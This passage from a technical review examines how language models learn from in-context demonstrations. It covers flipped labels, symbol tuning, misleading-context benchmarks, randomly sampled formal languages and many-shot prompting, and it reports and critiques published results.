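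In a test on Qwen3-235B that fitted this description, the prompt contained correct three-digit sums with × in place of the plus sign. Early demonstrations could sharply change the probability of the correct digits, but later ones changed it less. When the sign varied at random between ×, / and −, large changes continued even in prompts with up to 50 demonstrations. The model already knew addition, so the test concerns unfamiliar notation for a known task.

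### Shifts that training can prepare for

Training need not match the test closely for in-context learning to work. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can cope with large changes in how common different tasks are. Their training tasks are regression problems of varying difficulty, where smoother functions are easier to learn. A central step in their proof is the following bound:

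$$\text{excess error} \le 4R\sqrt{\left(\chi^2(\mu, \pi) + 1\right)\mathcal{E}} + 2B$$

The excess error is the error beyond unavoidable noise. R is a limit on the size of the correct predictions, and ℰ measures how far the transformer falls short of the ideal Bayesian predictor on the training distribution π. B is the error of that ideal predictor on the test tasks, whose distribution is μ. The amount of shift enters the formula only through the chi-squared divergence, which for a finite set of tasks is

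$$\chi^2(\mu, \pi) = \sum_t \frac{\mu(t)^2}{\pi(t)} - 1$$

Suppose a task makes up 1% of the training data and all of the test. The divergence is then 99, and the first term of the bound is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. This term depends on the square root of ℰ, so the transformer can offset the increase by reducing ℰ to a hundredth of its value. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough training data can make ℰ as small as necessary. The ideal predictor also adapts to the task's difficulty, with its error falling faster on smoother functions as demonstrations accumulate, although the prompt doesn't specify how smooth the function is.

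Their simulations are consistent with the theorem. A 24-layer transformer given 30 demonstrations of functions with five inputs had about the same error whether or not the test tasks were shifted.

If a test task has zero probability in training, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The robustness result is therefore compatible with the Bayesian limit, since it applies to tasks that were rare in training and the limit applies to tasks that were absent. Ma and colleagues list four cases where fine-tuning may still help: a change in the set of possible tasks, a transformer that is too small, too little pretraining data, and a very large shift. The theorem doesn't give the model size or amount of data required, so it cannot show that a particular language model is robust.

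### Testing the account on large models

The Bayesian account is hard to test on commercial language models because outsiders seldom know what those models were trained on. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the exact support of a pretrained model cannot be observed, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new for a frontier model.

Whether a task lies outside the support depends on how the model generalises from its training data, which is itself in dispute. Searching the training text for exact matches would not settle the question. A model trained on coins with biases from 0 to 1 gives some probability to every range of biases, so a coin with a bias of exactly 0.2317 is not new to it in any important sense, even if no training sequence used that value.

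In the extreme case, the account rules out almost no tasks. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that gives some prior probability to every distribution a computer program can generate. A prompt could make it imitate any of them, but the prompt might have to be extremely long. If language models resembled this predictor, a strange task with a nonzero prior could still fail in practice because it needed too many demonstrations. One could then test the account by estimating how probable tasks are under a model's prior and checking whether the less probable ones need more demonstrations.

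Another test of whether a model's predictions are Bayesian doesn't require knowledge of the training data. If the order of the observations is irrelevant, a Bayesian predictor's expected forecast must stay the same when it reads data drawn from its own predictions. For example, the counting rule for coins starts with a 1/2 probability of heads and moves to 2/3 after a head or 1/3 after a tail, which average to 1/2. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical models, describes research that found that large language models violate this condition and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

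If that is right, the zero-prior argument does not strictly apply to these models, because it assumes exact Bayesian prediction. But departing from Bayesian prediction can make a model worse as well as better. If a model's predictions drift as it processes its own output, that drift does not by itself enable it to learn a task outside its training. The violations weaken the theoretical case for a hard limit, but direct tests on new tasks are needed to show what the models can do.

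## What happens when demonstrations contradict what the model believes?

A prompt can also fail when the model knows a suitable rule but has a strong habit of applying a different one. Researchers usually test this by flipping the labels in the demonstrations:

```
The soup arrived cold. → positive
We stayed for a second dessert. → negative
The waiter forgot us twice. → positive
Best noodles in town. →
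```

The correct answer is "negative" according to the demonstrations, but "positive" according to the ordinary meaning of the words. Unlike random labels, these labels follow a consistent rule that can be learned. The rule combines two familiar steps, judging sentiment and swapping two words, so a failure here is weak evidence about whether the model could learn an unfamiliar rule.

Most studies keep the true labels for the test reviews, so accuracy should fall towards zero if the model follows the prompt. A model that is right 80% of the time with ordinary labels would be right 20% of the time after a perfect flip. With two equally common labels, accuracy near 50% means the demonstrations have weakened the prior without overriding it. Some studies also flip the test labels, so a high score means the model followed the prompt.

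### Model size and instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), using six two-label datasets and 16 demonstrations per label. Flipping all the demonstration labels hardly changed the accuracy of small models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale.

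Model size is probably not the whole explanation, since even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance. The paper classes all GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes its conclusion about size partly circular.

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM did, and its accuracy never fell significantly below chance. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM outperformed the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning seemed to improve learning from demonstrations but to increase reliance on prior knowledge even more. Instruction-tuned models can still follow flipped labels, as text-davinci-002, part of OpenAI's InstructGPT family, did.

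Kossen and colleagues filled the context windows of Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with demonstrations whose labels were flipped. Models that could do a task with ordinary labels generally learned the flipped ones to some extent. This included smaller models, contrary to what Wei and colleagues had reported. But the models remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels. The researchers measured this uncertainty with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over several labels. For Llama 2 70B on movie reviews, entropy was 0.17 higher with flipped labels. If the logarithms are natural, that is roughly the difference between 95% and 88% confidence in one of two labels.

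The gap had stopped shrinking by the time the context windows were full, so Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations could not fully overcome what the models had learned in pretraining. These windows were short by current standards, so the plateau doesn't show what thousands of demonstrations would do. The researchers also told the models that the labels were flipped. This helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference with more of them, so the remaining gap was probably not due to the models treating the flipped labels as errors.

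In the same paper, models given the labels A and B learned either assignment equally easily. They learned these labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones. Together with the private-message test, where the rule itself was new, this suggests that novelty can be less of an obstacle than a conflict with the prior.

The position of the demonstrations also mattered. When the label rule changed halfway through a prompt, the models tended to follow the later rule, even though the prompt contained equally many examples of both.

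### Are small models unable to flip?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (November 2025) concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. It tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight classification datasets with one to eight demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The paper defines this rate, under flipped demonstrations, as

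$$P(\hat y = y \ \text{ and } \ \hat y = \phi(y))$$

where ŷ is the model's answer, y the true label and φ(y) the flipped label. Since φ(y) always differs from y, no answer can equal both. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would also score zero, so the measure cannot show whether any model did.

The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix are more useful. These are for movie reviews with flipped demonstrations, scored against the true labels:

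| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

Four of these five models were still moving quickly towards the flipped rule when the experiment stopped. Across the five two-label datasets, accuracy with eight demonstrations was below 50% in 13 of 40 model-dataset combinations and below 40% in six, but never close to zero. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had lower accuracy than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five datasets, which fits the earlier comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

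With more than two labels, a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has adopted the demonstrated rule. For news articles, the demonstrations replaced each of four topics with the next one in a fixed cycle. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 85.6% with correct demonstrations to 43.9% with these. But the demonstrations mostly disrupted the model's answers rather than teaching it the new rule, since only 20.8% of the answers followed that rule and about 35% matched neither the rule nor the correct topic.

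Other evidence suggests that small models can follow flipped labels if they get enough demonstrations, so eight may be too few. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with just over a billion weights, could learn the flipped tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

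Gao found that, in one model family, the preference for the demonstrated label over the usual one rose gradually as size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The prompt's influence on the answer came through attention heads that look up labels in the demonstrations, while the influence of the words' meaning came from elsewhere in the network. This looks more like two competing influences than a fixed limit on small models.

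### Training a model to rely on the demonstrations

Symbol tuning is one way to strengthen the influence of the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets, after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. A training prompt might label praise "83" and complaints "wagon", so the model can infer the task only from how the inputs and labels are paired.

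Symbol tuning made the models much better at following flipped labels on datasets they had not trained on, even though the fine-tuning data contained no flipped labels. The researchers flipped the test labels too, so a higher score means the model followed the flip more often. The average score rose by 26.5 points in the model with 8 billion weights and by 34.0 points in the one with 540 billion, but it was still not significantly above guessing. Symbol tuning largely removed the resistance to flipped labels that instruction tuning had added, but the models clearly followed the flip on only some datasets.

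Fine-tuning also helped on tasks other than classification. On tasks such as removing the last element of a list, the smallest model improved by 18.2 points and the largest by 3.6, although the fine-tuning data contained no such tasks. However, the smallest model dropped 6.3 points on new tasks with ordinary labels and instructions. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge.

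### When the model has the skill but doesn't use it

Demonstrations can also help a model set aside a misleading prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that take images as well as text. Such a model often answers "2" when asked to count the legs of a peacock edited to have three. The demonstrations were other images with correct answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". Unlike flipped labels, these answers matched the images, but both the answers and the images conflicted with what the model had learned about animals.

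The benchmark covered counting, colour, shape, direction and position. With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on edited images that contradicted the prior, but by only 2.9 points on images that agreed with it. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on the edited images and lost 1.6 on the others. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, they should have helped on both kinds of image.

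A second experiment showed more directly that the model's image representation already contained the information needed to count the legs. Without demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model counted them correctly 32.1% of the time. When the researchers blocked the parts of the representation that identified the animal, accuracy rose to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 28.2%. Giving the model sixteen demonstrations instead raised accuracy to 54.4%.

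Demonstrations did not always help, and adding more sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3.5 4B improved with four demonstrations, but with 16 it did worse than with none on four of the five tasks. On the direction task, its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 22.3%. Qwen2.5-VL 3B also fell below its accuracy without demonstrations. Prompt length may be a cause, since 16 or 32 images with text can exceed 100,000 tokens. The larger Qwen3.5 model kept most of its gains.

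The demonstrations also did not reliably improve a weak skill. When the images showed 8 to 16 plain shapes, with no animal to mislead the model, demonstrations helped with some counts and hurt with others. This supports the researchers' view that demonstrations can bring out an ability that a prior suppresses but do not readily create a new one.

Demonstrations can override a correct answer, just as a model's prior beliefs can. In an experiment from *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat" and the query described a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights were right at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but later layers replaced it with "cat".

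A score near zero is not enough to show that a model has learned an opposite rule if all the demonstrations have the same label, because the model may only be copying that label. The demonstrations in a flipped-label test should contain both labels equally often, so that copying a single label scores about 50%.

### When should a model follow the prompt?

The flipped-label test counts following the prompt as success, but the prompt alone doesn't show what the user wants. A column of reversed labels could be a deliberate code or a spreadsheet error. The model should follow a deliberate code, since the user can define labels freely, but if the reversal is an error, keeping the labels' ordinary meaning gives the more useful answer.

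A model has more reason to resist demonstrations when they misstate facts. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,500 prompts with such demonstrations in seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. In one, a user presents a personal theory that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, followed by three worked examples. The user then asks for the "actual average net force" on a real 4 kg object that accelerates from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The user's rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8 because force depends on the change in velocity.

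The benchmark's main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of correct answers among those that match either the facts or the false rule:

| Model | Followed the false rule | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.9% | 13.6% |

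These 2026 models often act on a rule that contradicts textbook knowledge, so it is implausible that models are generally unable to override their priors. The test is not directly comparable to the flipped-label experiments, because the prompt states the false rule as well as demonstrating it. In smaller Qwen3 models, though, the demonstrations had a larger effect than the statement. Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.8 points, compared with 7.5 for removing the statement.

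Some of these answers may not be mistakes. A user who sets out a theory and works through three examples may want the fourth worked out in the same way, and the word "actual" is a fairly subtle sign that they don't. *MisleadQA* (2026) provides a less ambiguous test, using questions that six models had first answered correctly without any context. Adding a false statement that applied to the question led them to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time, while adding a true statement that did not apply misled them 29.3% of the time.

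Frontier models still have defaults, too. GPT-6 Astra's uneven success with ICLWorld's three conflicting rules suggests that these defaults influence what it does in longer tasks.

Training a model to follow demonstrations can make it easier to mislead. When Li, Liu and colleagues applied symbol tuning to Qwen3-14B, its score on a general test of in-context learning rose from 72.3% to 77.2%, but its Reality Rate fell from 24.1% to 8.3%. The Reality Rate fell similarly for Qwen3-8B but hardly changed for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Conversely, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that several methods that train only for resistance to misleading context made models worse at using correct context or at answering without any misleading material.

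Li, Liu and colleagues therefore trained models on matched pairs of prompts. The demonstrated rule applied to the question in one prompt of each pair, while the wording of the other indicated that it did not, for example because the rule was private or not in use. The training raised the Reality Rate of Qwen3-14B to 36.9% and of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.5% to 43.3%, and both models also improved on the general test. Qwen3-4B's Reality Rate did not improve, and all the trained models still chose the false rule more often than the facts.

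The right balance between context and stored knowledge also depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) report in *Task Matters* that making models rely more on the context helps when the context contains everything they need, but hurts performance on tasks that require stored knowledge.

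## How do language models do on simple invented tasks, and do more demonstrations help?

Flipped labels contradict what the model learned in training. On an invented task, such as completing strings in a made-up language, the model should have no strong prior to overcome, so a failure is better evidence about how well it learns from examples. But many invented tasks are hard, so the most informative experiments use simple ones and compare the model with a reference learner.

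### Languages drawn at random

In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) separated novelty from difficulty by drawing languages at random from a very simple family. Each language uses the letters a, b and c and is defined by a machine with three states. Each letter moves the machine to a state that depends only on its current state and that letter. Each state outputs either 1, meaning the string so far belongs to the language, or 0, meaning it doesn't. There are only 78,786 such languages, so some may have appeared in training data. "Unseen" here means the random draw doesn't favour well-known languages.

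In the first task, the model sees 30 letters with the machine's output after each one except the last, and has to predict the missing output. In a shorter example from the paper, the output is 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even:

```
a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a?
```

The answer is 1, because the last "a" is the sixth. The reference learner is an n-gram model, which doesn't count the a's. It takes the last n − 1 symbols, finds earlier occurrences of the same sequence, and predicts the symbol that follows them most often. A 2-gram model uses only the final "a". Earlier in the string, 0 follows "a" three times and 1 follows it twice, so the model wrongly predicts 0. A 3-gram model uses "0a", which occurs twice earlier in the string and is followed by 1 both times, so it correctly predicts 1. If a sequence has no earlier match, the model uses a shorter one.

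In the second task, the model sees 30 ten-letter strings from the language and the first five letters of another string. It has to add one to five letters so that the whole string belongs to the language. These are some of the results, where each language model's score is the better of two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning:

| Method | Predicting the output | Completing the string |
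|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer / random letters | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| 2-gram | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| 3-gram | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| Search through all three-state machines | 96.4% | 100.0% |

None of the 25 language models matched the 4-gram model on either task. On the completion task, none scored higher than the 84.7% achieved by a program that picks one common ending and adds it to every string. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting outputs, and Llama 3 did about equally well with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

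Gupta and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The newer commercial models could read such strings, since they made no errors when asked whether a string matched a stated pattern. The transformer architecture is not the obstacle either, because earlier research found that transformers trained on similar languages learn new ones better than n-gram models do.

### Knowing what kind of rule to look for

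The researchers also varied how much the prompt revealed about the source of the outputs. One version explained that a three-state machine had produced them. Another described the same machine as a house with three rooms, whose walls are red or green and whose portals lead from room to room. Both asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scores for predicting the output were:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Machine explained | House with rooms |
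|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 74.2% | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| o3-mini | 72.8% | 74.7% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 83.6% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse when asked to write out their reasoning. To see why, the researchers read 60 of Claude's explanations for one language, from the version of the task with rooms. In this language, a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the output is 1 when the sum of the letters is divisible by three. Claude's explanations usually included the fact that an "a" never changes the output, but none identified the sum rule. Claude scored 93.5% on cases that could be solved using local patterns like this and 43.8% on the rest, where the 6-gram model scored 60.7%.

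GPT-5 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When the prompt specified that the rule was a three-state machine, GPT-5 did as well as the exhaustive search. It could therefore find the particular machine from 29 outputs, so something else must explain its lower score with the plain prompt. It may not have tried the right kind of rule, or it may have stopped at an easy pattern because the plain prompt's only instruction was to continue a sequence.

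This result weakens the paper's conclusion that language models cannot generalise to entirely novel language tasks. The n-gram model also has an advantage over a language model with a plain prompt, because the assumption that the last few symbols matter most is built into its program. That assumption suits many small machines, but it is simple enough that a good general learner should be able to find it.

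Explaining the structure helped less with completing strings. GPT-5's score rose to 87.5% with the explanation about rooms but fell to 66.0% with the technical one. Dou and colleagues also found that models had more trouble discovering rules in data than applying rules they were given.

### Nine tasks, with and without the rule

de Wynter's nine artificial tasks cover a wider range of rules. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations, and each made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the items the wrong label as a check on memorisation, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

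Most of the prompts described the task, and many of them stated the rule. The parity prompt, for example, explained that the label is 1 if the string has an even number of zeros. High scores with these prompts do not show that a model learned the rule from demonstrations. The version that replaced the instructions with random words is a better test of that. The table gives the highest average accuracy across models for each kind of prompt, and the score of the best simple classifier where de Wynter trained one:

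| Task | Any prompt | Random words as instructions | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Does the path visit every point of a graph once? | 89% | 68% | – |
| Is the vending machine's balance correct? | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Do the moves connect two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 74% | – |
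| Do the operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Do the moves solve the maze? | 63% | 54% | – |
| Is the second half the reverse of the first? | 61% | 51% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's balance? | 16% | 8% | – |

Guessing would give about 50% on every task except the last. On pattern matching (the "abcabb" task), the models did nearly as well as the label noise allowed, even without usable instructions. On reversal and maze solving, they scored close to guessing unless the prompt described the task, so up to 100 demonstrations taught them little about these rules.

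De Wynter emphasises the 31-point gap between pattern matching and maze solving because a finite automaton can carry out either task, so a learner with a general method for such rules should handle both. But this classification describes how much memory a machine needs to apply a rule, not how many examples a learner needs to find it. The maze descriptions were also much longer, averaging 429 characters compared with 40 for the pattern-matching strings.

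The simple classifiers (decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and small neural networks) beat the language models' best average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter compared them. The best individual language model beat the classifiers on every task except parity. But each classifier learned from 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. So unlike the n-gram comparison, this one doesn't show whether the language models failed to use information in their demonstrations.

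Some of the improvement up to 50 or 100 demonstrations comes from better formatting. With two demonstrations and no instructions, the models averaged only about 20% on several two-answer tasks, far below chance, because the scoring program couldn't read many of their answers. But excluding unreadable answers reduced the average slope of improvement only slightly, from 5.4 to 4.7, so the demonstrations mostly helped in other ways.

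### When test items differ from the demonstrations

De Wynter drew all the demonstrations from one distribution and the test items from five, at distances δ of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 from it. Accuracy fell as δ rose. The average slope was −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations include step-by-step solutions, −0.5 for prompts that describe the task, and −0.4 for demonstrations alone.

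The paper doesn't give a unit for these slopes, but percentage points per step between neighbouring values of δ would fit the other figures. For example, GPT-4o's slope with chain-of-thought prompts was −2.7, and its accuracy across the five distances had a standard deviation of 4 points. Five values that fall by 2.7 points at each step have a standard deviation of 3.8.

On this reading, chain-of-thought accuracy fell by about 6 points over the whole range, and accuracy with demonstrations alone fell by less than 2. A gradual loss of 6 points is weak support for De Wynter's description of in-context learning as "brittle" under such shifts. GPT-4o's loss of about 11 points is more serious. Accuracy may also have dropped sharply on some tasks without this showing in the average, since the slopes for chain-of-thought prompts varied widely.

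The shifted items were often longer too. Pattern-matching strings grew from an average of 40 characters to 179, and reversal strings from 86 to 567. Reversal had the steepest decline of any task. Part of the decline may therefore reflect harder inputs.

Long strings could be a particular problem for chain-of-thought prompts. The worked solution in the sample pattern-matching prompt has at least one sentence for every character. A similar solution for a 179-character string would take several thousand tokens, but the models could write at most 1,024. The paper's averages exclude some failures caused by token limits, so it is unclear how much these cut-offs affected the slopes. When de Wynter excluded unreadable answers from the score, the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became "hard to spot".

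*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) varies the demonstrations instead. Its tasks require a model to infer general hypotheses from observations about an invented hierarchy of concepts. Eight demonstrations helped slightly more if their hierarchies were as deep as the one in the question. Demonstrations with only one level produced no significant improvement. This fits de Wynter's general finding that demonstrations work best on similar items, although one-level examples may simply omit steps that deeper problems need.

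### Tests that include reasoning models

De Wynter excluded reasoning models because researchers cannot control their built-in chain of thought, and conjectured that they would do better but still struggle with complex tasks and shifted data. Gupta and colleagues' results for o3-mini and GPT-5 support the conjecture that reasoning models do better only under some conditions. Both models predicted outputs very well when told what kind of rule to look for, but without that information they did no better than some small models that answer directly.

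*MatheMagic* (2025) gives a more favourable result for reasoning models. It changes the rules of mathematics and tests whether models can infer the new rule from 0 to 512 examples. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. Two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights showed no clear improvement at any number of examples. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% accuracy but dropped sharply beyond 128 examples.

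More complex formal languages are still difficult for at least some reasoning models. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), OpenAI's o3 was only 25% accurate on context-sensitive languages, where the symbols allowed in one place can depend on distant parts of the string. This result agrees with de Wynter's conjecture about complex tasks. However, a model can score low on such a language because it has trouble applying the rule as well as because it has trouble learning it. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses formal languages to compare prompting directly with weight updates.

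### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

Since GPT-3, context windows have grown to hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *AdapShot* (2026) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first systematic study of such many-shot prompts. That 2024 study found that hundreds of demonstrations improved performance substantially. Bertsch and colleagues, whose study first appeared the same year, found that performance kept improving as they added examples, especially on tasks with many possible labels. They also found that the order of the examples mattered less in long prompts.

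These improvements need not come from learning a general rule. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two Gemini models up to 200 demonstrations, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the query. Similar demonstrations often worked better when there were few of them, but their advantage shrank as more were added. On a dataset of questions with 50 labels, performance with similar demonstrations hardly changed after the first 50 demonstrations, while performance with random ones was still rising at 200. This is consistent with extra demonstrations helping mainly by making a close match to the query more likely. The small transformers of Wang and colleagues similarly copied labels from matching examples.

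*AdapShot* also describes a study by Zou and colleagues that separates tasks where a few similar demonstrations are enough from tasks where the model has to use all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some got worse by 16,000 on the second. A model is more likely to need information from many examples when the rule is new to it.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether more examples help on their random languages by giving an 8-billion-weight model from the Mistral NeMo family between 30 and 600 of them. As the number rose, the model overtook the 4-gram and 5-gram models at predicting outputs and roughly matched the 6-gram model. By then, a 7-gram model did better still, because longer sequences had begun to recur. The language model also improved at completing strings but never reached the 4-gram model. More examples thus helped it on rules it was unlikely to know, but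 it never beat the best n-gram model given the same examples.

In other tests, adding demonstrations eventually made performance worse. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) studied translation into languages with little training data. Quality stopped improving at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations and then tended to decline, although the models could accept a million tokens. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), long prompts had lower accuracy than a prompt with no demonstrations. The paper attributes this to two causes. Length itself impairs reasoning, and demonstrations tend to distract the model from the problem.

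The decline can also begin much earlier. *QCalEval* (2026) asks models to classify plots from the calibration of quantum computers, an unusual kind of image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% with no demonstrations and 84.7% with five, while Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, rose from 49.2% to 81.5%. All five Qwen3.5 models, with 9 to 397 billion weights, did best with one demonstration and then got worse. Context length is not a convincing explanation with so few demonstrations. Small model size is not the cause either, because the largest Qwen model had the weakest peak.

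### How many demonstrations are wasted?

A model can keep improving with more demonstrations and still need far more of them than the task requires. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured this in small transformers trained from scratch. Each task was a curve made of sine and cosine waves with up to ten frequencies, and the transformer had to work out from noisy points how many frequencies the curve contained and how strong each wave was. The test curves came from the same distribution as the training curves, so every test task was a new member of a known function class.

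The reference learner was the best possible predictor for these data. It fits ten regressions, one for each possible number of frequencies, and weights their predictions by how probable each number is after the demonstrations. If N(r) is the number of demonstrations that a learner needs to bring its error down to r, the measure of waste is

$$R(r) = \frac{N_{\text{transformer}}(r)}{N_{\text{optimal}}(r)}$$

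The ratio was at most about 1.1 for modest targets, which took the transformer about 19 demonstrations or fewer on average, and rose to about 1.45 for the most demanding targets. At a ratio of 1.45, a transformer would need 87 demonstrations to reach a target that the optimal learner reached with 60.

Joo and Klabjan explain the rise by splitting the transformer's error into two parts. One is the error of the optimal learner, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is the transformer's excess error, which stopped shrinking after a few demonstrations. A simple case shows the effect. Suppose the optimal learner's error after t demonstrations is 1/√t, and the transformer always adds 0.02:

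| Target error | Demonstrations, optimal learner | Demonstrations, transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 157 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,112 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | Never reached | – |

A small excess error hardly matters while the optimal learner is still very uncertain, but later it accounts for most of the remaining error. This would explain why in-context learning can look excellent with ten demonstrations and poor with a thousand.

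The paper calls this inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, which is a stronger claim than it proves, because its theorem assumes that the excess error stays above some minimum. Joo and Klabjan observed such a minimum in their models, and larger networks and longer training prompts lowered it without removing the inefficiency. But on the regression tasks that Ma and colleagues studied, a large enough model with enough training data can reduce this kind of error below any such minimum. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a commercial language model on ordinary text, because the optimal learner for such text is unknown.

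### Demonstrations with worked solutions

Many-shot studies have mostly used classification, where a demonstration is just an input and a label. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested demonstrations that include a worked solution, using up to 128 of them on mathematics problems and questions about detective stories. It reports that more demonstrations steadily improved classification, even in models without built-in reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, those same models were erratic and often got worse. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lost accuracy in mathematics. Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generally improved.

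The detailed scores are less uniform, even for reasoning models:

| Task and model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Detective stories, Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Detective stories, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-14B did not improve in geometry until the last increase in the number of demonstrations, and it did worse on the detective stories with 128 demonstrations than with 16. GPT-5.2 improved steadily on the stories but not at all in geometry. Evidently, more demonstrations don't always help, even for reasoning models.

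Built-in reasoning seems to contribute where demonstrations help. With 128 geometry demonstrations, turning off Qwen3-14B's thinking mode lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 65.8%. Choosing demonstrations with questions similar to the test question improved results on classification but worsened them on the reasoning tasks. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so copying from the nearest example is a poor strategy for these tasks.

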